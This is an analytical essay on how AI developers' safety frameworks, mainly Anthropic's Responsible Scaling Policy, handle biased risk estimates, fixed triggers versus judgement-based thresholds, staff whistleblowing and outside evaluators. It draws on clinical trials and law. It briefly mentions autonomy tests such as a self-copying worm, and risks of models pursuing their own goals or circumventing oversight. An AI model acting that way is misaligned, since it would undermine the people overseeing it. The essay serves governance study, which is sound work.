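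Psychologists have tried something similar, with mixed results. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compares studies that won a prize or badge for publicly posting their plans with similar studies that had not posted plans. The preregistered studies had larger samples but reported just as many positive results. Registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, look more promising. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) reports that they tend to contain fewer positive findings. It also describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, and judged the registered reports much more rigorous and no less creative.

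An author who posts a study plan is still the only person checking whether the study followed it. With a registered report, an editor has approved the plan, and the author no longer needs a positive result to get published. Either change could explain the difference. AI developers can likewise bring in an outsider or reduce how much depends on the answer.

### Who reads the results

Researchers often look at the results of a clinical trial before it ends, because it would be wrong to go on giving patients a harmful treatment or withholding an excellent one. But each extra look gives them another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If they look twice and apply the usual 5% significance threshold each time, a treatment that does nothing has about an 8% chance of appearing to have an effect.

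Trial researchers therefore set a stopping boundary in advance. In a trial of whether treating a symptomless infection in pregnancy prevents premature birth, the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* plans one early analysis, when the outcomes are known for half the women. To cross the boundary then, the result must be so strong that chance alone would produce one like it only 0.31% of the time, compared with 4.97% at the end. Because the early threshold is stricter and half a trial gives a noisier estimate, the treatment has to look about twice as effective at the early analysis as at the end.

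In *ADEPT*, a trial of feeding for premature babies, an independent data monitoring committee reads the early results. The staff and researchers, apart from those who supply the figures, "remain ignorant" of them unless the committee recommends a change. In earlier generations, according to *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012), researchers or their funders usually monitored the data themselves, with no accepted numerical criteria and often with the results widely known. AI developers now test their own models much as those researchers monitored their own trials.

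Stopping boundaries in medical trials are less rigid than they look. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment* (2024) describes a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after treatment for varicose veins. The monitoring committee approves the boundaries before it sees the unblinded data, but a steering committee can decline its advice to stop. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* (2018), the researchers thought it impossible to specify in advance exactly what proof should stop the trial. They gave their committee a rough guide instead, a difference of at least three standard errors (three times the typical error of the estimate). Medicine seems to rely less on automatic rules than on keeping the results away from people who want the treatment to succeed. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and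 elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, asks researchers to state who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop.

*Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* (2022) reports a concern that independent statisticians know too little about the disease or the trial's design, and may misread the data they are supposed to guard. This would be a greater problem in AI, where the people who understand a model best usually work for the company that made it. But the specialists who read the results also have more influence in AI, because deciding whether a model could "significantly help" an amateur build a weapon takes much more interpretation than counting premature births.

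### What a fixed line does to the pressure

An example shows how a line drawn in advance helps and where it stops helping. Suppose a delay would cost a company 100, and safety specialists see a 10% chance that releasing the model would do harm worth 2,000. The expected harm is 0.10 × 2,000 = 200, which exceeds the cost of delay, so the company should wait. If the specialists lower their estimate to 4%, the expected harm falls to 80 and the company releases the model. When the evidence would support anything from 3% to 15%, a person who hopes to launch can arrive at 4% without lying, by giving the model the benefit of each doubt.

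Suppose the company sets its line at a 5% chance of harm, where waiting and releasing cost the same (100 ÷ 2,000). This fixes the cost of delay at 100 and the cost of harm at 2,000. Without the line, an executive who accepted the 10% estimate could still argue for a launch by claiming that the delay would really cost 250, or that the harm would cost only 900. With the line in place, those arguments no longer help. The estimate of the chance is still open, though, and all the pressure to launch now falls on whoever reads the test, because a reading below 5% saves the company the 100 that a delay would cost.

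Now suppose that crossing the line leads to a long pause that costs 1,000. An estimate below 5% is then worth ten times as much to the company as before, though the evidence and the specialists are the same. The pause is also disproportionate, because paying 1,000 to avoid a harm of 2,000 makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 50%. For every estimate between 5% and 50%, the rule forbids a release that is worthwhile by the company's own calculation. Specialists who understate the risk can then sincerely believe that an honest estimate would do more damage.

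The example assumes that the company cares about all the harm, most of which would fall on other people. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm would expect to lose 20 by releasing, even with an honest estimate of 10%, and would release. Only a rule that the company has to obey, or a penalty for breaking it, could correct that, because better judgement cannot.

### The pressure at Anthropic

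Karnofsky thought the slowdown that the old policy attached to its next thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company" while doing the public little visible good. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. Williams and Freund see the same incentive in the policy's design, and add that its escape clause would have created another. A company that used the clause would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even when it added a lot.

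He also writes that he does not think Anthropic "actually made unreasonable calls". This should count for less than his report of the pressure. If Kunda is right, people whose hopes have biased their judgement do not notice the bias, so an honest insider would say the same whether or not it had happened. "Unreasonable" is also a lenient standard. The shaded 4% in the example is a reasonable call, since the evidence permits it, but it is on the wrong side of the line. His report of the pressure is more credible because, although it helps the case for the policy he wrote, it does not flatter his employer, and he describes having felt the pressure himself.

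Anthropic has generally made declarations under its safety policy when the consequences were light. In May 2025, with the filters nearly ready, the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. While the higher thresholds meant a pause, it did not announce that any model had reached them. In November 2026, after it had largely removed the pause from the policy, it told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. This is what one would expect if heavy consequences discourage declarations. But the models were also far more capable by late 2026, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose awkward facts.

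### Lighter consequences or an outside reader

Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause, which made bad news less damaging for the company to report. A Risk Report now only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest as a result. He says that under the old rules the company would constantly have had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were good enough, and that he would not have wanted to work on the reports in those conditions.

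In the example, this reduces the loss from giving an honest estimate of 10% from 1,000 to perhaps 10, for the embarrassment of publishing it. But the estimate no longer triggers a delay. Someone still has to choose to lose 100 by waiting, and the temptation to shade the estimate returns when they make that choice. If the leaders instead publish the 10% and launch anyway, Anthropic's policy requires them to discuss how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what the company did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund doubt that such an admission would cause the outcry that breaking the old pledge would have.

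Critics would rather have outside organisations assess the evidence than let the company grade itself. The company answers that no established organisations exist to do this. Williams and Freund reply that it could help create some, for example by committing to work with them.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for going slowly on outside review. A reviewer would see secret material and have the standing to criticise the company in public, and the company could hardly rebut unfair criticism without revealing the secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety research, and employees' donations could become a major source of income for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. He thinks government agencies will not want to publicly judge individual companies. He concedes that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower,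 and attributes its present level partly to lack of time.

The worry about unfair criticism is the weakest of these reasons, because a reviewer whose criticism the company could easily answer would also be easier to pressure. Clinical trials suggest a compromise, in which a monitoring committee reads the data in confidence and advises the people in charge of the trial without issuing a public verdict. A reviewer could likewise give Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a confidential assessment of the tests. The public would learn less, but the company's own specialists would no longer be the only people deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold.

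An outside reader would not fix the problem that troubled Karnofsky most, which is that a commitment can force a company to spend far more than the risk justifies. If crossing the line costs 1,000 and the honest estimate is 10%, a reader who cannot be swayed forces the company to spend 1,000 to avoid an expected harm of 200. If crossing the line instead leads to a sensible delay costing 100, the estimate can still slip from 10% to 4% without anyone outside noticing. A developer could adopt both proportionate consequences and an independent reader, since they solve different problems, but Anthropic has done much more to make consequences proportionate.

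Karnofsky's broader objection is that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, because AI changes quickly and a rule that looked wise can end up forcing the wrong action. This is a serious argument against deciding years ahead where to draw the line, but a much weaker one against deciding in advance who will judge the evidence. The doctors running the RESTART trial could not say exactly what evidence should stop it, but they still decided beforehand who would make that judgment. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic was already arranging an outside review of its current Risk Report and wanted such reviews to become regular as soon as possible. Anthropic had not committed to them below the highest level of capability.

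## Fixed triggers compared with judgement-based standards

Lawmakers, like the RESTART doctors, have to either set a limit in advance or leave the judgement for later. They can ban driving above 55 miles an hour, or ban driving at an excessive speed and let the courts decide what was excessive. Legal theorists call the first a rule and the second a standard. A fixed trigger in a safety framework is a rule, while a phrase such as "a strong argument" is a standard. Employees who object to a launch have to rely on whichever the framework contains.

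### Rules and standards in law

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards, so people subject to a standard have to guess what the court will decide. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. Writing a rule is worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, as it does for drivers, but not when it may arise only once.

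In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong answer. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep the room peaceful will turn away a well-behaved guide dog and admit a screaming child. Schauer thought such mistakes could be worth accepting, because rules also decide who holds power. People can apply a rule without anyone having to trust their judgement, which is why rules appeal to junior staff. For example, someone can see that a test is three days late without knowing any virology.

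Kaplow's reasoning suggests that a developer should write rules for what it does often, such as testing models, and standards for what happens rarely, such as a model becoming able to help build a weapon. But he assumed that a court would apply the standards, whereas a company applies the standards in its own safety framework. An employee who thinks the company has fallen short must therefore make that case to the people who decided it had complied.

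### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has tried both forms, so its successive versions allow a comparison within one company.

| Version | Wording | What someone needs in order to see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests "every 3 months" | A calendar |
| 1.0 | Tests after "every 4x increase in effective compute" | Internal training figures |
| 1.0 | Threshold met if "at least 50% of the tasks are passed" | The results, and confidence that the testers tried hard |
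| 2.1, March 2025 | "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away" | The full case, and the expertise to judge it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | An agreed measure of progress |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress" | An agreed measure, and knowledge of what leaders expect |
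| 3.4 | "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | The unredacted argument, and the expertise to judge it |

Version 1.0 set a safety margin larger than the growth in effective compute it allowed between rounds of testing. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a company would have needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. Anthropic aimed to make its tests trip when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that only just avoided tripping them could grow at most fourfold before the next round, which would still leave a margin of at least a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

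The cut-off for autonomy, a model's ability to act and survive without human help, was just as specific. Anthropic listed five example tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a simple worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass a given task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and at least three of the five about 77% of the time. Anthropic deliberately set the bar low to catch a model before it became reliable. But for weapons, the company set no number and asked whether access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse".

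These precise rules made lapses easy to find. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted three lapses besides the late tests. Staff had replaced the example autonomy tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. They had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company thought none of this had added much risk. It changed the policy where staff had missed a numerical requirement or departed from the listed tasks, and began tracking the gaps where they had left out the basic techniques.

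In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the prespecified tests with an affirmative case, a written argument that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Version 2.1 required staff making this case to map the likely routes to harm and to test the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, and forecast how much the scores would improve with further training.

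Version 3.0 recommends a similar standard to the industry, a "strong argument", but Anthropic conceded that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### Biology: clear tests, unclear answers

The wording of the lowest weapons threshold has hardly changed since March 2025. The threshold still depends on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic tried to make this more definite in version 2.1. Assessors were to consider people with money and up to a year but no expertise, and compare what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The company admitted that this comparison was hard to make in practice. It also kept a more specific list of worrying abilities but treated it as sensitive, so most outsiders could not check a model against it.

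Anthropic's models passed the quick tests, but these mainly measure knowledge, and someone with good instructions can still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic therefore supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous in February 2026, which Anthropic attributed partly to stronger models coming out before such studies finish.

A trial that Hong and colleagues published the same month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, shows how this can happen. The researchers gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the success rate 1.4-fold, but the plausible range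 was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered novices or more than doubled their success. By the time the trial appeared, Anthropic had already released newer models than those the novices had used.

A fixed trigger would have given a clear answer here, but that answer would have depended on the test chosen in advance and would not have established whether the models were dangerous. If Anthropic had written in 2023 that passing the quick tests meant crossing the threshold, its models would have crossed it. They would not have crossed it on this trial's results if the company had required a trial with a statistically significant effect.

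Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ASL-3 applied unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. The standard was vague, but it gave cautious employees a strong position because anyone could ask whether the company had shown this. It had not done so for Opus 4, so ASL-3 applied. Who bears the burden of proof may matter more to safety staff than whether the text is a rule or a standard. In version 3.4, Anthropic accepts a comparable burden only when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and otherwise recommends it to the industry.

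The default was less useful outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found that it could make only a weak case while it was uncertain itself.

### AI research: from a job to a speed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model reached the lower threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the higher one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration, which the company defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level.

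At first, staff could easily rule out both levels, because a model that could not do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" by itself could not replace a researcher either. Once models could do such tasks, staff had to judge directly whether they had reached the threshold.

For the November 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic surveyed 18 of the staff who used the model most to help judge whether it could do a colleague's job. The median respondent reported that the model had doubled their productivity, and the mean was more than threefold, but none believed that it could replace an entry-level researcher. The survey counted for more because the model scored near the maximum on the company's own research tests, leaving little room for a better model to score higher.

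METR (2026) reviewed the argument about AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk" because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR also had evidence from its own 2025 trial that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR noted that much of the other evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

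METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not allow for AI speeding up research a great deal before it could do all of it. Doubling engineers' output without replacing any of them may matter more than automating one junior role.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, which left that threshold out. Williams and Freund point out that this also removed the requirement for an affirmative case. Until then, employees who believed that the new model could replace a junior researcher could point to a sentence in the policy and to a document that the company would have to write. Some of the loss is offset, because Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its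 strongest models, and Risk Reports now cover some of the same material. But the company had chosen to write the sabotage reports, whereas the threshold would have obliged it to write the affirmative case.

Anthropic has repeatedly had to clarify the threshold that remained, two years of progress in one, although it sounds more like a measurement. Readers could not tell whether it meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified the pace. Version 3.4 addressed a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to its previous rate. Anthropic decided that this doubling would not count, because the trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

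The figures are no more settled. In 2025 Anthropic estimated normal progress at 35-fold a year by multiplying the gains from more computing (4.2), more efficient algorithms (2.8) and improvements made after training (3). Two years of progress at that rate, compressed into one, would be about 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000. Without the improvements made after training, it would be about 140-fold. The illustration in version 3.4, which also leaves out those improvements, gives 81. An employee who wanted to show that the company had crossed the threshold would first have to win an argument about what counts as progress.

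### November 2026

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

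METR's figure measures something different from the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The threshold covers the models' abilities as a whole, while METR measured performance on tasks with clear goals, which may improve faster than other abilities. Anthropic also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research, but AI tools were already coming into use during METR's comparison period. Allowing for those tools could make the true acceleration larger than METR's figure, while counting the other abilities could make it smaller. Few people can work through these differences, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

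Zinner reports that on 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic made its declaration to investors, which was based on future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

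The 2025 wording had already covered "observed or projected" acceleration. Counting expectations has a clear advantage, because a company that waits to observe a doubling may have no time left to prepare. But expectations are hard for staff to contest. In a separate review that month, METR judged that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. An employee who thought so in August could have argued that the company should already expect a doubling, and leaders could have answered, perhaps sincerely, that they did not expect one.

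### Gaming, ageing and the last word

Fixed triggers and judgement-based standards can both be gamed, but gaming a fixed trigger leaves more evidence. Under version 2.1, a model with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, and five months of later improvements, did not need a full round of tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered one. A company that kept stopping at 3.9 would look suspicious to anyone who saw the figures. Testers can also get a low score by not trying very hard, but a later reader may notice which techniques they left out, as Anthropic's own reviewers did. Gaming a judgement-based standard is harder to detect because the people writing the case can be slightly generous about each uncertainty, as the specialists who hoped to launch were in the earlier example, without writing anything false.

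Fixed triggers go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its example autonomy tasks within a year. It also decided that the abilities they tested did not require ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing. The weapons standard lasted much better. But vague wording alone does not make a standard last. Anthropic had to revise the AI research threshold twice within five months of writing version 3.0. The weapons wording describes what people could do with a model, which is close to the harm the company wants to prevent. The research wording describes the speed of progress, which is a proxy for the harm, and each new circumstance raised a question about how to measure that speed.

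In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that people who apply rules tend to soften them with exceptions, while people who apply standards tend to invent rules. Anthropic did both when it replaced its numerical cut-offs with an affirmative case and defined "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of pace.

The strongest argument for fixed triggers is that leaders must publicly change the policy to overrule them. Under version 1.0, if a model tripped a test before the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and analyse the danger. Leaders could conclude that the test had been too cautious, but they then had to write new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. Under version 2.1, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and only had to inform the board and the Trust. Both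 versions left leaders free to go ahead. But an employee who disagreed could quote an amendment, whereas a decision based on judgement might leave them only the argument that leaders had found strong enough.

Anthropic has also narrowed staff access to the argument. Under version 3.0, it shared complete Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. The company reasonably cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. But while any employee can check whether a fixed deadline has passed, staff who want to dispute whether an argument is strong need to read all of it.

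### A trigger that starts a review

A framework can combine fixed triggers with judgement-based standards. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework used a trigger to decide when to assess a model and a standard to interpret the results. The testing schedule started a full assessment, which the company aimed to finish within about a month, and an inconclusive result counted as crossing the threshold. This combination is close to what Kaplow's reasoning recommends. Employees could insist on the assessment without claiming to know its outcome.

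Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the outside review can become compulsory only after leaders judge that the company has crossed the AI research threshold. Serious omissions from the published Risk Report then make the review compulsory, although the board or the Trust can find such omissions even if the chief executive disagrees. The fixed duty is valuable, but staff cannot trigger it because they have to wait for leaders to declare the threshold met.

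Anthropic mentions a remedy in the same document, saying it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. For example, the company could promise an outside review whenever progress on a named set of tasks reached one and a half times an agreed earlier pace. METR's November estimate would have been well above that threshold. The reviewers could then have debated whether well-specified tasks were representative and how much of the speed-up came from AI, without anyone having to settle those questions before the review began. Because a false alarm would lead only to a review, managers would also have much less reason to explain the measurement away.

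An early trigger could soon trip for every model and become uninformative, as the quick biology tests did. In version 2.1 Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and an early trigger would need a similar promise. It would also need a default for inconclusive reviews, which would probably be common. If the default were to carry on, a company could satisfy the rule by commissioning reviews and ignoring the doubts they raised. A default of keeping the stronger safeguards until someone made the case for removing them would give staff the same kind of support they had over ASL-3.

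## The channels through which staff can invoke a framework

A rule that puts the burden of proof on the company helps an objector only if somebody has to hear the objection. Suppose Anthropic has launched Heron, the imaginary Claude model from earlier, and a researcher there then learns that the company has loosened Heron's biology filter for a large customer. The researcher thinks this breaks the Responsible Scaling Policy.

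Staff with a concern about the framework would probably start by asking about it in a company chat channel, as Anthropic staff occasionally do. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could file a report, try to reach the board, talk to an outside evaluator or go to a regulator.

### Reporting inside the company

Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the policy under their own names or anonymously. Since February 2026 they can also make an informal inquiry, according to Anthropic's policy updates page. They can go to at least two people, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejected. If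 the company confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the same officer approves launches, interprets the policy and receives complaints about both, and so may already have decided that Heron's exemption is allowed. Anthropic has partly dealt with this. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better protection of AI whistleblowers, reports that complaints about the officer used to go to the company's president. Now at least one recipient must be a board member, though Anthropic does not require that director to be independent of management.

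Anthropic does not list the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust among the recipients of employee complaints. This is a pity, because a trustee convinced by an employee could do more than most recipients. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

Procedural breaches are the easiest to report. A researcher would have a clear case if Anthropic went more than six months without a Risk Report, or released a model on a marginal-risk argument without the approval of the board and the Trust. Heron's exemption is harder to challenge. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong over time but allows the specifics to change, so the officer could answer that other safeguards make up for the looser filter.

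OpenAI staff can report legal or policy violations and suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework through an anonymous Integrity Line, which has been open around the clock since April 2024. Reports go to the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams. These teams are further from the launch decision than Anthropic's officer is, but they may also know less about what the framework requires. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has pressed for nonprofit control of OpenAI, points out that after the company's restructuring the nonprofit kept total control only in the narrow area of safety and security, under commitments that state attorneys general obtained. A safety complaint could therefore matter to the nonprofit and the attorneys general even if the company's managers rejected it.

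Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's revised policy. California law now requires every large developer to have an anonymous internal channel, but outsiders cannot compare these channels without seeing their rules.

Reporting internally carries some risk. AIWI cites 2021 figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where 75% of successful cases came from people who had first reported inside their company, as did 95% of documented retaliation cases. If the two groups were otherwise alike, internal reporters faced retaliation at about six times the rate of the rest (95/75 divided by 5/25). The groups probably differ, and an employer can only punish a reporter it knows about, so the figures do not show that staff should avoid internal channels. They do show why anonymity matters, but it is hard to keep in a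 small field. If only a dozen people know about Heron's exemption, the officer may be able to guess who complained.

### The explanation owed in the next report

Most disagreements never become complaints, but staff can still invoke a framework informally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how colleagues resisted looser filters by pointing out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update. Anyone in the meeting can make this argument before the decision, without accusing a colleague of breaking a rule. Managers can still make the change if they are willing to defend it in writing. Karnofsky likes this arrangement because it discourages changes that increase risk "without completely tying our hands".

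He also found that writing the report on the ASL-3 safeguards was useful in itself. The staff had to gather information from many parts of the company, which showed them where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

Version 3 extended this duty to explain. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. The next report must also cover missed Roadmap goals and decisions to use certain new models internally. The researcher who objects to Heron's exemption could ask how the company will describe it. The question would matter only if the exemption counted as noteworthy and the people in the room minded explaining it. Staff also can't ask about a change they don't know about, such as the eleven months when Anthropic's filters were off on the contractors' platforms.

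Staff criticism of a draft Risk Report goes to the board and the Trust, so an employee can raise an objection with both without filing a complaint. Since April 2026 the policy has also allowed the drafters to use the feedback to improve the report. This is sensible, but the directors may think a criticism is settled if it has already led to a small change in wording.

Anthropic notes that, after publication, employees with the unredacted version can also object if they think the public version omits so much that an outside review would be compulsory for a model over the automated-research threshold. It has not said how it will choose the 200 or more people who receive the full text. The safeguard would be stronger if the group included people who had criticised earlier reports.

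OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Under its Preparedness Framework, employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 gives staff their strongest protection, but it covers only some of them. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, and from making any rule or contract that prevents those disclosures. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. A researcher who works on Heron's safeguards would probably qualify, but the salesperson who negotiated the exemption and an outside contractor would not.

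The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the statute or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

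Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter on the investigation every month and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report. All covered employees must receive notice of their rights.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an early order to stop it, and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

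Staff whom SB 53 leaves out, and those who work elsewhere, have to rely on more general laws.

| Law | Who can use it | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Public agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Violations of law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Supervisors, public bodies | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
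| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Supervisors, government agencies | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Internal channels, authorities, in some cases the public | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's. It helps staff mainly because, from January 2027, breaking its requirements for published frameworks and incident reports will violate state law, and section 740 allows staff to report such violations. Illinois's law is the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who interviews staff could learn things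 that the company's own reports leave out.

The EU's Code of Practice focuses on company culture. It lists signs of a healthy culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that staff actually use, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against workers who take well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities. These are examples of good practice, so they are harder to enforce than the directive. The directive itself is of little help against an American employer, and most of the people who apply these frameworks work in the United States.

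### Which document counts in court

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But Anthropic's framework for this purpose is its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, rather than the RSP. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and explains that it handles legal requirements "through separate documents".

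The researcher therefore has to work out which document the company has broken. If Heron's exemption breaches the compliance framework, it violates state law, and a covered employee can report it to the Attorney General with legal protection. A promise that appears only in the RSP doesn't have that legal force, so an employee who reports a breach of it depends mainly on Anthropic's own channel and its promise not to retaliate. The two documents also cover different risks. For example, Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattacks, but the RSP's thresholds do not.

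The RSP still has some indirect legal weight. SB 53 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that Heron's filter applied to every customer, while knowing about the exemption, the statement could be illegal even though only the RSP required the report. Williams and Freund observe that Risk Reports contain broadly the information SB 53 expects in the quarterly summaries developers send the state, so an employee who saw both would notice inconsistencies.

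Anthropic's plans to sell shares give staff another channel. The company made its November declaration about automated research to investors, and the SEC handles false statements in securities filings. Federal law protects employees who report securities violations to the SEC. They would have to show that the company had misled investors, which is a different question from whether a model was safe.

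OpenAI's staff face a similar split between two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for California and the EU, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models circumventing oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further, because its Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. An employee who thought a training run lacked those safeguards could cite the Preparedness Framework, but might find no equivalent requirement in the legal document.

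This separation is reasonable because it lets a company promise more in its voluntary document than it would if it knew a court might read every sentence. But staff then have the least legal protection for the promises that go beyond the law.

### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, which would give staff new people to take concerns to. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR, which will publish its results. It is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal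 tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

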